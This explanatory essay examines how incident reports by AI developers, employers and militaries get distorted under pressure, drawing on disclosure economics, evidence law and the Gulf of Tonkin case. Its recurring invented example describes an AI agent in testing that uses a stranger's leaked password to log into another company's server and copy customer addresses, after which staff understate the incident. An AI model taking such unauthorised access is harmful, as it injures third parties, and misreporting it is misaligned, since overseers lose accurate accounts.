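# The integrity of incident reports by governments and AI developers under political or commercial pressure

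## What an incident report is and how it can mislead

An incident report is an account, given to a superior, a regulator, an affected party or the public, of an event that caused or could have caused harm. Armies, hospitals, airlines, factories and AI companies all write them, but they define "incident" differently. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board uses the word for lesser events, which its page for journalists, *Media Resources*, defines as occurrences "other than an accident" that affect or could affect the safety of operations. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harm events and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The definition in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* is based on a list of harms, including disruption of critical infrastructure and violations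 of human rights. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares such definitions and finds that most of those written for policy require harm to have happened, while the volunteer-run AI Incident Database also includes near harm. The same event can therefore belong in one register but not in another, even when everyone reports honestly.

The people best placed to report an incident are usually those who were there, but they often have something to lose by reporting it. An interested reporter is a person or body that reports an incident and stands to gain or lose from the report's contents. American courts had to decide how far to trust such reporters after a train hit a car at a crossing in West Stockbridge, Massachusetts, on Christmas Day 1940, injuring the driver and killing his wife. Two days later, the train's engineer gave a statement to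 an assistant superintendent of the railroad. The engineer died before the trial, and the railroad offered his statement as a routine business record.

In *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), Judge Frank wrote for a federal appeals court that the trial judge had been right to exclude the statement. He reasoned that courts trust routine records because record keepers are accurate out of habit, the people who deal with them would catch an error, and their employer would punish one. An employer who expects a lawsuit has little reason to punish an error in its own favour. Frank compared the statement to the "protests" that ships' crews write after a disaster. An earlier court had said that in these "the waves are almost always mountain high, the winds never less than a hurricane".

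One of his colleagues, Judge Clark, objected that hardly any grocer's account book would pass this test. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, the Supreme Court also excluded the statement, but Douglas's opinion (1943) relied less on motive than on purpose, because the railroad had prepared the report for litigation rather than for running trains. The drafters of the later federal rules of evidence took a middle course, under which courts admit records of a regular activity unless the source or the circumstances "indicate lack of trustworthiness". Their notes (U.S. Code, 2013) add that some courts had accepted accident reports required by statute, because the writer then had a purpose other than the coming lawsuit. Courts can also doubt the motives of public officials. In a ruling published on the legal site Justia, an appeals court considered "possible motivation problems" when it upheld the exclusion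 of a state trooper's accident report.

Clark's objection is still reasonable. Nearly everyone who keeps records has some interest in them, so an interest is a reason to check a report but doesn't prove the report false.

### From detection to release

An event passes through six stages before a public account of it appears: detection, recording, classification, drafting, sign-off and release. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, traced a similar sequence for American workplace injuries. They adapted an Australian model in which each step filters out some injuries, leaving those that are "fewer and more severe". For an injury to reach the national survey, a worker has to notice it, connect it with the job, think it worth mentioning and tell a supervisor. The supervisor then has to believe the worker and log the injury, and the survey has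 to sample that log.

The rest of the discussion uses an invented case. A laboratory is testing an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by running commands on computers) three weeks before putting it on sale. In 6 of 400 test runs, the agent finds a password that a stranger left in public code and uses it to log in to another company's server. In one of those six runs, it also copies a table of customer addresses.

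The laboratory's monitor covers the agent's written answers but not its network traffic, so no alarm sounds. This is under-detection, where nobody reports an incident because nobody noticed it. Automated monitors miss many incidents in ordinary operation. In a set of incidents at generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite from Yan and others, people rather than monitors detected 38.3%. Pressure may still have contributed earlier, if a manager rejected network monitoring because someone would have had to sort through the alarms.

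Nine days later an engineer comes across the connections in a log. She mentions them in a chat channel, and her team lead suggests adding a line to an existing ticket about network faults. Six log-ins to someone else's server become one line in that ticket, with no record that they occurred among 400 runs. Without that denominator, a reader cannot judge how often the agent does this. Azaroff and colleagues describe a baseball-cap factory whose managers did much the same with injuries, entering new and old ones in a single report. Merging can be legitimate, since Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many as an open question.

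The engineer might also have said nothing. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls the worker's own report "the very first step", and workers can easily skip it. Azaroff and colleagues summarise a study of 98 employees at several industrial sites, in which more than 85% had a work-related illness or injury and fewer than 5% had officially reported one.

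At the classification stage, under the laboratory's rules, "unauthorised access" goes to the legal department and a "test environment fault" stays with the team. The lead picks the fault, reasoning that the test network should never have had a route to the internet. This is misclassification, which means putting a real event in a category that is less serious or that nobody has to report. Factories have done this by classing injuries as first aid. In 1997 the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, cited a plastics plant whose human resources manager had limited the injury log to cases that needed a hospital stay, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments. Loose rules make misclassification easier. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from notification, under which companies did not report thefts when the thief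 had also taken the key.

A week before the launch, the other company finds the intrusion in its own logs and asks for an explanation, so the laboratory has to draft one. The engineer's version gives the 6 runs, the 400 and the copied table. The communications team's version says the agent "briefly reached an external system in a small number of runs". That is true, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the agent had used a stranger's password or that the laboratory now has customer addresses on its disks. Misleading wording can also become obstruction. Wei and Heim describe investigations in which car manufacturers gave the US road safety regulator misleading and confusing answers and denied that the faults it had identified affected safety, though one manufacturer later recalled cars for those same faults.

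The draft then goes to the people who must sign it. A lawyer cuts a sentence saying that a colleague had asked for a network block a month earlier, because it would help a plaintiff. The head of product wants to hold the report until after the launch. The explanation of the cause is probably the part most vulnerable to pressure at this stage. Azaroff and colleagues cite an observation by Silverstein and others that employers may record injuries in ways that protect the business from liability, particularly when they identify the source of the injury and the event that caused it.

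Two months after the event, the laboratory releases its account, which includes a sentence that was in nobody's draft, saying that no customer data left the server. The engineer's log contradicts it. The sentence is knowingly false if the person who added it had read the log, and otherwise a mistake that one email would have prevented. The laboratory also chooses what to tell each audience. It may have given the other company full figures under a confidentiality agreement and sent the regulator nothing, while the public gets the mild version.

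### Misreporting and honest error

Misreporting is any departure in a report from what its author knew or could easily have found out. Different kinds of misreporting require a critic to prove different things and rule out different innocent explanations.

| Kind | What a critic has to prove | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | The author knew the statement was untrue when making it | The author had seen only a summary |
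| Omission | The author knew the fact, and it would have changed a reader's judgement | The detail would have helped an attacker or exposed a private person |
| Delay | The author had facts fit to report well before the release | The inquiry was still overturning its own findings |
| Misclassification | The rules, as written, put the event in a more serious category | The rules were vague, or the author did not know them |

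The table omits under-detection because a laboratory cannot report what nobody there knows. But the words "could readily have known" matter in borderline cases. For example, a manager who switches off network logging so that there will be nothing to find, and later writes that the company has no record of any intrusion, has misreported.

Honest early errors need the most care because they can look just like falsehoods from outside. Investigators who publish early expect to be wrong about some things. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, posts *Preliminary Accident and Incident Notices* for events of the past ten business days and warns that everything in them is subject to change. The NTSB issues a preliminary report roughly a month after an accident. Wei and Heim think a similar arrangement may suit severe AI incidents, where the company would file a quick first report and could amend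 it as it learns more. An early error becomes misreporting once the author learns of it and doesn't correct it. A critic therefore most needs to know when the author learned the truth, and the size of the mistake matters less.

Ignorance produces errors too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* lists employees' fear of reporting alongside definitions that are hard to apply and employers who do not know the rules. Blaming every error on confusion is as easy a mistake as assuming every error is deliberate. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns auditors that if they concentrate on the risk of error, they may overlook the risk of fraud.

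### Where the pressure comes from

Commercial pressure comes from share prices, legal liability and product launches, and it often involves a specific sum of money or a deadline. Azaroff and colleagues note that compensation claims can raise an employer's insurance premiums, and that in construction a contractor's record of claims affects its chances of winning work. In the invented case, counsel struck the sentence because of liability, and the launch caused the wait.

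Political pressure comes from careers, elections and war aims. It is harder to measure in money than commercial pressure, and it can affect the agency that is supposed to collect the reports. Wei and Heim point out that a regulator may avoid inviting incident reports if it expects them to reflect badly on its own reputation. Political and commercial pressure can also occur together. At certain periods, American employers with low recorded injury rates could qualify for exemption from government inspection, and low rates improved supervisors' evaluations inside the same companies.

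Pressure can raise a count as well as lower it. Frumkin and others, whom Azaroff and colleagues cite, argued that hospitals have a strong incentive to get workers' compensation to pay for underinsured patients, which would raise the number of work injuries in hospital records.

Either kind of pressure can take the form of an order. Some employers warn their staff not to tell a doctor that an injury happened at work, and a witness or a memo can prove that they did. People can also feel pressure without being told anything, because they expect a bad reaction, and this leaves less evidence. Azaroff and colleagues observe that some workers fear punishment for reporting even where no risk of it can be shown. In a 1993 survey of service workers at Baltimore hospitals, 42 of the 108 who had been injured in the past year had left at least one injury unreported, and among the most common reasons was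 not wanting the supervisor to think them careless.

Bonuses for low injury counts, or a company goal of no reported injuries, fall between the two. A manager who sets such a goal can truthfully say they never asked for a false report. The same may be true of the laboratory's team lead, who has heard at every meeting that the launch cannot be delayed. Investigators who look only for an instruction will not find one and may clear everyone.

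### What would count as evidence

A gap between a report and the facts does not show that pressure caused it. The most direct evidence is an earlier internal record, such as a log, a ticket or a draft, that shows what the author knew and when. The engineer's draft would be strong evidence of the laboratory's omission, since it contains the figures that the public version lacks. It would not be conclusive, because drafts can contain honest errors and an editor may cut a number because it is wrong.

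Comparing incident reports with an independent count is a way to check a whole series of them at once. *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports* found that Brazil's health system received a yearly average of 170,429 notifications of work-related diseases and injuries, while the social security ministry recorded 651,341 reports. Notification to the health system is compulsory nationwide, so the smaller number is a strong sign that many cases never reached it, though the figures don't show why.

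Two incomplete lists can also be used to estimate how many cases both missed, a method called capture–recapture. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021) applied it to Sweden's national injury register and the records of a labour market insurer in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*. In the method's simplest form, the estimated total is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in each list and m is the number in both. If one list has 600 injuries, the other has 500, and 300 appear in both, the estimate is 1,000. The lists together hold 800 different injuries, so about 200 are in neither. The formula assumes that being in one list makes an injury no more likely to be in the other. Injuries that workers are too frightened to tell anyone about are missing from both lists, and if there are many of them, the estimate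 is too low.

Pressure to meet a target may also leave a break in the data at that target. At the plastics plant with the $200 rule, an auditor would look for treatment bills that bunch just below $200. Gradual changes are harder to interpret. In *Wounding the Messenger*, Azaroff, Lax and colleagues argued that the sharp fall in American injury rates during the 1990s was probably due in part to the spread of insecure work, which kept some employees from reporting injuries, but safer workplaces would also have lowered the rates.

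One way to tell the two apart is to compare injuries with deaths, because deaths are harder to hide. Workplaces with fewer than 50 employees reported relatively few injuries but had higher fatality rates, which Oleinick and others took as a sign of lax record-keeping. Other researchers have found that small workplaces are generally less hazardous, so this check is open to dispute. Lax record-keeping can also occur without pressure.

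Testimony can show who asked for a change and what reason they gave, which figures cannot. But witnesses, including the engineer at West Stockbridge, have interests of their own. A log showing what the laboratory knew, together with testimony from someone who was in the room when the sentence was removed, would persuade most readers, but either one alone would leave room for argument.

### Why known cases do not give a rate

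All of this evidence comes from misreports that somebody uncovered because a document survived, an outsider kept a separate record, a lawsuit forced the release of papers or a participant talked. A successful misreport looks like any other report in the archive. The filter model therefore also applies to misreports, and the ones that become public are presumably fewer and more serious than those that stay hidden.

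Suppose historians know of 20 false reports by an agency. The agency made about 40 if half of all such reports come to light, but about 2,000 if only one in a hundred does, and the 20 files can't show which rate is right. They are still good evidence of how reports are falsified, because they can show who changed a report, at which stage, and what revealed the change. Estimating how often it happens requires comparing records or auditing samples that weren't chosen because of a scandal.

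The selection probably also favours some kinds of misreporting over others. A forged entry or a written order leaves evidence, but an engineer's decision not to open a ticket leaves almost none. Collections of known cases are therefore likely to overstate the share of falsehoods and direct orders, and to understate how often people stay silent or act on what they expect their superiors to want.

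## What theory predicts about reports by interested parties

Economists have studied decisions that leave no trace by reasoning from incentives rather than from known cases. They assume that a reporter wants to look good and that the reader knows this, then work out what the reporter will disclose and what the reader will infer from silence. Most of their models concern sellers and buyers, but a laboratory reporting on its own AI agent is much like a seller who knows more about the goods than the buyer does.

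### Why silence can give a reporter away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He may say nothing or make a vague claim, but he may not lie. If he says that there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well give the true number.

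Economists call this argument unravelling, because silence becomes untenable first for those with the best results to report and then for everyone below them. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are equally likely to fall anywhere from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. The remaining silent students then average 2.45, so those above that figure reveal their grades too, and the process continues down to 2.0.

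Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but may not misstate them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never accept a guess by the buyer that is lower than the truth. Since a rational buyer's guesses are right on average and never too low, they can't be too high either, which means the salesman has hidden nothing that matters.

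If this held for incident reports, a ban on lying would be enough to secure disclosure. The laboratory in the invented case would publish its 6 log-ins in 400 runs because customers would otherwise assume something worse. In Grossman's model, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against fraud.

Milgrom and Grossman both acknowledged that the argument needs strong assumptions. Milgrom noted that buyers in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". An outsider can confirm that six reported log-ins took place, but would find it much harder to confirm that there was no seventh. Grossman's result requires claims that someone can check easily, and he gave "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" as an example of one that nobody can. The laboratory's phrase "a small number of runs" is similarly hard to check.

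Readers also have limited time. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k pieces of data, and the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer therefore assumes that the rest are no better, but never learns what they are. The reader of a ten-page summary of thousands of test logs is in a similar position.

Disclosure can also be expensive. Smith sets out a model, due to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, in which publishing costs a fixed amount c. The firm publishes only results above a cutoff T, where T − c equals the average of the results below T. If results are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If publishing costs a tenth of the range, the firm therefore withholds the worst fifth of results, even when everyone knows that it has them.

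Real readers may not be suspicious enough of silence. In experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, described in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to their stated beliefs about the receivers. Unravelling depends on readers treating silence as bad news, and a reporter who expects them not to will stay silent.

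### When outsiders cannot tell whether the reporter knows

Unravelling can fail even when readers are perfectly rational and disclosure is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. One explanation is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for uninformed.

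To apply the model to the laboratory, let v be the outcome of its test runs on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better and all values are equally likely. The laboratory detects v with probability p, and otherwise has nothing to report. If it detects v, it can publish the figure truthfully or stay silent. Outsiders give the laboratory a rating of v if it publishes, and their best guess of v if it doesn't.

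Suppose the laboratory hides every outcome below some cutoff t. Silent laboratories then come in two groups. A share 1 − p of all laboratories detected nothing, and their average outcome is 1/2. A share p·t detected an outcome below the cutoff and hid it, and their average is t/2. Outsiders' best guess is the weighted average of the two groups. A laboratory exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this guess must equal t:

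t = [(1−p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1−p) + p·t]

Multiplying out gives p·t² + 2(1−p)·t − (1−p) = 0, and the positive solution is t = √(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p)). When the laboratory has a 0.5 chance of detecting the outcome, t is about 0.41. When the chance is 0.9, t is about 0.24.

| Chance of detection, p | Cutoff, t | Share of all outcomes detected and hidden, p·t | Share of silent laboratories that are hiding something |
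|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 12% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Better monitoring shrinks the range of outcomes that a laboratory can hide, because outsiders find it harder to believe that the laboratory saw nothing. But it also detects more bad outcomes, and in this example the share of outcomes that laboratories detect and hide rises until p reaches 0.75. A regulator that pushed an industry from poor to fair monitoring could therefore increase concealment at first.

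The effect also depends on outsiders knowing about the monitoring. If a laboratory raises its chance of detection to 0.9 while outsiders still think it is 0.5, they will rate silence at 0.41. The laboratory then hides 37% of all outcomes, rather than the 22% it would hide if they knew.

The suspicion hurts honest laboratories. A laboratory that detected nothing has an average outcome of 0.5, but outsiders rate it at 0.24 when p is 0.9. It would benefit from proving that it had nothing to report, for example by letting an outsider inspect its monitoring.

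The assumption of evenly spread outcomes is only for convenience. Smith shows that for any continuous distribution there is a single cutoff, which lies below the average outcome and falls as the reporter becomes more likely to be informed.

This model also suggests a way to detect concealment. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) considered what happens when investors learn bad news from someone else. If managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can infer that the managers had it all along. In the invented case, if the other company announced the intrusion and the laboratory replied the same afternoon that only 6 runs in 400 were involved, readers could infer that the laboratory had been withholding those figures. A reply two weeks later would be weaker evidence of concealment,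 since the engineers could have done the count in the meantime.

Whether Dye's assumption holds depends on the kind of information. Smith finds it plausible for drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders cannot predict, but doubts that a firm could lack worthwhile information about its own earnings. AI test incidents seem more like drug trials, because monitors miss some incidents and outsiders rarely know what a monitor covers.

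A bigger difficulty for the theory is that managers often volunteer bad news. Smith cites structural estimates by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often managers forecast bad results. The standard model assumes that managers care only about the current share price. They may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit over late disclosure, and either motive would make reporting more honest than Dye's cutoff implies.

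### How a duty to report can discourage looking

Requiring disclosure can discourage testing and so leave less to disclose. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller ran the test and disliked the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. Under a well-enforced duty to disclose, a silent seller cannot have tested, so buyers treat the product as average.

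With the same numbers, suppose disclosure is voluntary and outsiders think a laboratory is as likely as not to have looked for incidents. They rate a silent laboratory at 0.41. A laboratory that looks can publish any result above 0.41 and hide the rest, which gives it an average rating of 0.59. Its incentive to look is therefore about 0.17. If disclosure is instead a perfectly enforced duty, a laboratory averages 0.5 whether or not it looks. It gains nothing by looking, so even a small cost of monitoring is a reason not to.

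Economists disagree about whether the law should require disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that firms learn more about their products' risks when they may stay silent about bad results, so voluntary disclosure could leave society better off. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had earlier concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies such results, because a mandatory rule no longer gives the ideal outcome when owners know more than buyers before they investigate. In *The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018), stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the search for information.

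The effect is probably weaker for incidents than for a seller's quality tests. In the uniform example, information matters only because it changes how outsiders rate the laboratory. A real laboratory also needs its logs to repair faults, and an unnoticed intrusion can grow and do far more damage. The danger is greatest for monitoring that would mostly reveal harm to other people, such as the monitoring of network traffic in the invented case. A legislator can respond by requiring the monitoring as well as the report.

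### How large a penalty has to be

A duty to report also has to make concealment unprofitable. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company C in lost sales, compensation and repairs. Concealing it costs nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability q. The company then bears C anyway, plus an added penalty F. Concealment pays when

q(C + F) < C

which is the same as F < C(1−q)/q. Take an incident that costs $50 million to disclose and has a one-in-ten chance of discovery. With no added penalty, concealment has an expected cost of $5 million, so a company that cares only about money will conceal. The penalty has to exceed $450 million before disclosure becomes cheaper.

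The necessary penalty falls quickly as the chance of discovery rises, to $200 million when q is 0.2 and $50 million when q is 0.5. Lowering the cost of voluntary disclosure also helps. If a safe harbour cut that cost from $50 million to $10 million, while a company caught concealing still paid the full $50 million, an added penalty of just over $50 million would be enough.

Fines with a fixed ceiling, like those in some AI statutes, can deter companies from concealing lesser incidents but not the worst ones. If concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered (q = 0.1), and a company that is caught bears the cost of disclosure plus a maximum penalty of $450 million, it gains by disclosing any incident that would cost it less than $50 million to disclose. But if disclosure would cost $200 million, concealment has an expected cost of only $65 million.

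Making sellers pay damages to customers can reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2015) models a seller who, if caught withholding information, must pay buyers β times the amount they overpaid. When the seller must also return the overpayment, withholding is profitable as long as q(1 + β) < 1, which is the deterrence condition above with F = βC. When damages are too low to deter withholding, raising them leads sellers to disclose less over a wide range of cases. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more attractive. In the uniform example with an even chance of detection, where the seller keeps the overpayment but faces expected damages of half its amount, the cutoff for concealment rises from 0.41 to 0.45. A fine paid to the state would not have this effect, because buyers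 would not receive it.

The condition treats the company as one decision-maker who knows q. In practice, someone like the laboratory's head of product makes the choice, and may have collected a launch bonus and left for another employer before anyone finds out. The penalty on the company then has little influence on that person's decision.

The chance of discovery also rises with the number of incidents hidden. If a company has hidden ten incidents, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of exposure, the chance that at least one will come out is 65%. Investigators who then open the files may find the others. A company that habitually hides incidents is therefore easier to deter than the condition for a single incident suggests, provided that it thinks this far ahead.

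### When the supervisor has a reason to stay quiet

Most incident reports pass through someone whose job is to check them. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models an organisation with three levels: a principal who wants information, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent and sometimes finds nothing. He cannot forge evidence, but he can hide it and claim to have found nothing. When the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it.

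An agent can offer a supervisor favours instead of money. A safety reviewer at the laboratory, for example, might depend on the product team for a good appraisal, a transfer or an easier working life. If reporting the log-ins would cost the product team the equivalent of $100,000, the team will offer favours worth up to that much for the reviewer's silence. The principal can prevent the deal by rewarding the reviewer at least as generously for reporting the evidence. Even if no collusion occurs under this scheme, the risk of it means that the principal has to give supervisors larger rewards and agents weaker incentives.

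Tirole's model assumes that the principal wants the truth. This is reasonable for a factory owner who suspects waste, but a minister or chief executive may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one. If so, the person who designs the reviewer's pay does not want to break up the collusion, and only someone outside the organisation can do so.

The model also assumes that supervisor and agent can trust each other to keep an unlawful bargain that no court would enforce. Such trust takes time to build, so collusion should be more common between people who have worked together for years, and rotating reviewers should reduce it. Experimenters have since tested the part of the model about pay directly by changing who chooses and pays auditors.

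### Numbers that become targets

People can also distort a report when there is no one to bribe, if enough depends on a number in it. Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and that its use also distorts the activity it was meant to measure. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police count as solved. Detectives could raise it by offering a burglar leniency for confessing to a long list of unsolved burglaries. As a result, offenders who admitted to more crimes could be treated more leniently.

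If the laboratory's executives decide that no agent may go on sale after more than two "unauthorised access" events, engineers will have a reason to call the third a test environment fault. They may also start choosing test tasks that give the agent no opportunity to find passwords. An auditor reading the incident register would probably catch only the mislabelled event, because the choice of tasks would weaken the testing but leave every entry accurate.

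Campbell's law generalises from cases and does not predict how large the distortion will be. The distortion should be greatest where the people judged by a number also produce it and have some freedom in how they count. A log that a machine writes to a server outside the team's control should therefore be less distorted than a form the team fills in. The direction of the distortion depends on the target. Staff rewarded for filing many reports, for example, might file many trivial ones.

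### When nobody means to deceive

In the accounts so far, someone knows of a problem, or could know, and responds to an incentive. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) offers a different explanation for one of the best-known failures of internal reporting. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers first saw damage to the rubber seals in those joints in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, so they investigated, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and approved further flights. When worse damage appeared later, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

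Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People who work together come to treat as normal something that their own standards once ruled out. Each decision looks defensible compared with the last one, and each success seems to confirm it. They then report the problem to their superiors as an acceptable risk because they believe it is one. The laboratory's team lead could have concluded that the incident was a "test environment fault" in this way if earlier agents had made harmless connections to outside servers and he had filed each one under that heading.

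This matters for remedies, because a larger fine has little effect on people who do not think they are hiding anything.

Not everyone shared the relaxed view of the seals, which weakens Vaughan's explanation. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the recommendation. Vaughan answered that even this argument followed the organisation's ordinary rules for what counted as adequate evidence, and that schedule pressure had influenced those rules. But outsiders can't easily distinguish people who honestly lowered their standards from people who lowered them because the schedule required it. The case also shows how the process can work but not how often it occurs, since Vaughan chose it because it ended in disaster.

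### Telling the explanations apart

All these theories can explain why a report understates an incident, so an understated report does not favor any one of them. They are easier to tell apart by their predictions of what happens when circumstances change.

| Account | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unravelling | Informed reporters publish even poor results with no duty to do so | Readers know that a reporter is informed, and silence costs it nothing |
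| Uncertainty about what the reporter knows | Publicising the reach of a company's monitoring makes it disclose more, with penalties unchanged | Disclosure stays the same after outsiders learn what the company can detect |
| Discouraged looking | Testing and logging decline after a duty to disclose takes effect | Companies monitor as much as before, with no separate duty to do so |
| Deterrence | Concealment stops once q(C + F) exceeds C, and the costliest incidents are the last to come out | Penalties pass that level and concealment continues |
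| Collusion | The same evidence leads to a different report when someone else rewards the supervisor | A change in who rewards the supervisor makes no difference |
| Campbell's law | Distortion starts when a number acquires consequences, and similar numbers without consequences stay accurate | Both sets of numbers drift in the same way |
| Normalization of deviance | Private records describe the problem as calmly as official reports do | Private drafts are franker than the reports |

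Different explanations can apply to different stages of the same incident. In the invented case, the engineer's more candid draft rules out normalization as the explanation for the public wording, but normalization might still explain the team lead's earlier classification. An investigator could check how the team lead filed similar connections before the launch date was set. Normalization is more likely if he was already calling them faults, while Campbell's law fits better if he called them unauthorised access until the launch depended on the count.

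Some remedies for one cause of underreporting can also make another worse. A tenfold increase in fines should produce more reports if weak deterrence is the main problem, but it also gives companies a stronger reason not to monitor and to avoid classifying incidents as "unauthorised access". If recorded incidents then fell, a regulator could not tell from the count alone whether the agents had become safer, monitoring had become worse or engineers had changed the labels.

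## Military incident reports from Vietnam to the present

Armed forces record the same event at several levels of command. Years later, historians and inspectors can sometimes compare what officers wrote privately with what they told the public. This makes it easier to distinguish deceit from honest error than in most other organisations, although motives often remain in dispute.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

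On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. President Johnson had approved air strikes on North Vietnam within three hours of the end of the supposed battle. Congress then passed a resolution that gave him legal cover to expand the war.

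Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the second attack never happened. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and he used its files to work out that North Vietnam's navy was salvaging two boats that night, both of which the Americans had damaged on 2 August.

The August 1964 report of a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin began as an honest mistake. A Marine listening post intercepted an order telling some boats to prepare for "military operations" and warned the destroyers of a possible attack, although the intercepted text named no target. Crews expecting an attack saw flickering radar contacts and mistook the sound of their own propellers on sonar for torpedoes. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds. A Navy station in the Philippines had read the same message as an instruction to refuel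 a boat, but it sent its version at a lower priority, and that version came out two hours after the shooting had stopped.

Captain Herrick, who commanded the two ships, reported within an hour that the action "leaves many doubts", and he later suggested a search for wreckage.

Officials in Washington wanted firmer evidence, and that afternoon the NSA supplied a translated intercept in which the North Vietnamese appeared to report shooting down two planes and having "sacrificed two ships". Defense Secretary McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff used five pieces of evidence to conclude that the attack had occurred, and two of them came from this translation. Hanyok found that the station in the Philippines had translated "two ships" as "two comrades". The NSA had also combined two separate messages into one. The timing was wrong too, because the North Vietnamese must have composed the first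 message at about the moment the destroyers opened fire. One linguist recalled that the analysts had been unsure which battle the message referred to and had decided by a mental coin toss.

Haste and inexperience are a poor explanation for what the NSA wrote afterwards, though they could explain everything up to this point. In a summary on 6 August, the agency claimed that intercepts "demonstrate irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought the destroyers. Its evidence included the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy". The original was an instruction about what a boat should do *when* it met the enemy, and the Americans had intercepted it hours after the supposed battle.

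In October, the agency compiled a chronology. Hanyok identified 59 intelligence products relevant to the events of 4 August. The chronology included only six, all of which could suggest hostile intent, and left out the other 53, including those about the salvage work. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, the NSA gave them material from this chronology. The report failed mainly because its drafters omitted evidence, and the omission lasted because later officials treated the draft as the record.

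Hanyok called the summaries "deliberately skewed", but he found no memo ordering anyone to skew them. He also rejected the idea that the administration had pressed the agency for a particular story, because the participants firmly denied it. He thought they believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it.

This may be too generous, since the people denying the pressure had an interest in doing so. He also quotes Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, who said that everyone knew Johnson disliked uncertainty and that officials had been told to give the facts without commenting on the quality of the evidence. Officials in that position would feel pressure even without an order.

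On 18 September 1964, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same waters, and a search found no debris. This time, the NSA corrected a listening station's warning of a further attack, and Johnson did not retaliate. The agency may have learned from the August incident. It may also have found the warning easier to correct because Johnson had not yet ordered bombing in response to it.

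The finding that there was no attack is more secure than the finding of deliberate skewing. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, accepted that Hanyok had made a convincing case against an attack. But he disputed some of the article's claims, and Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

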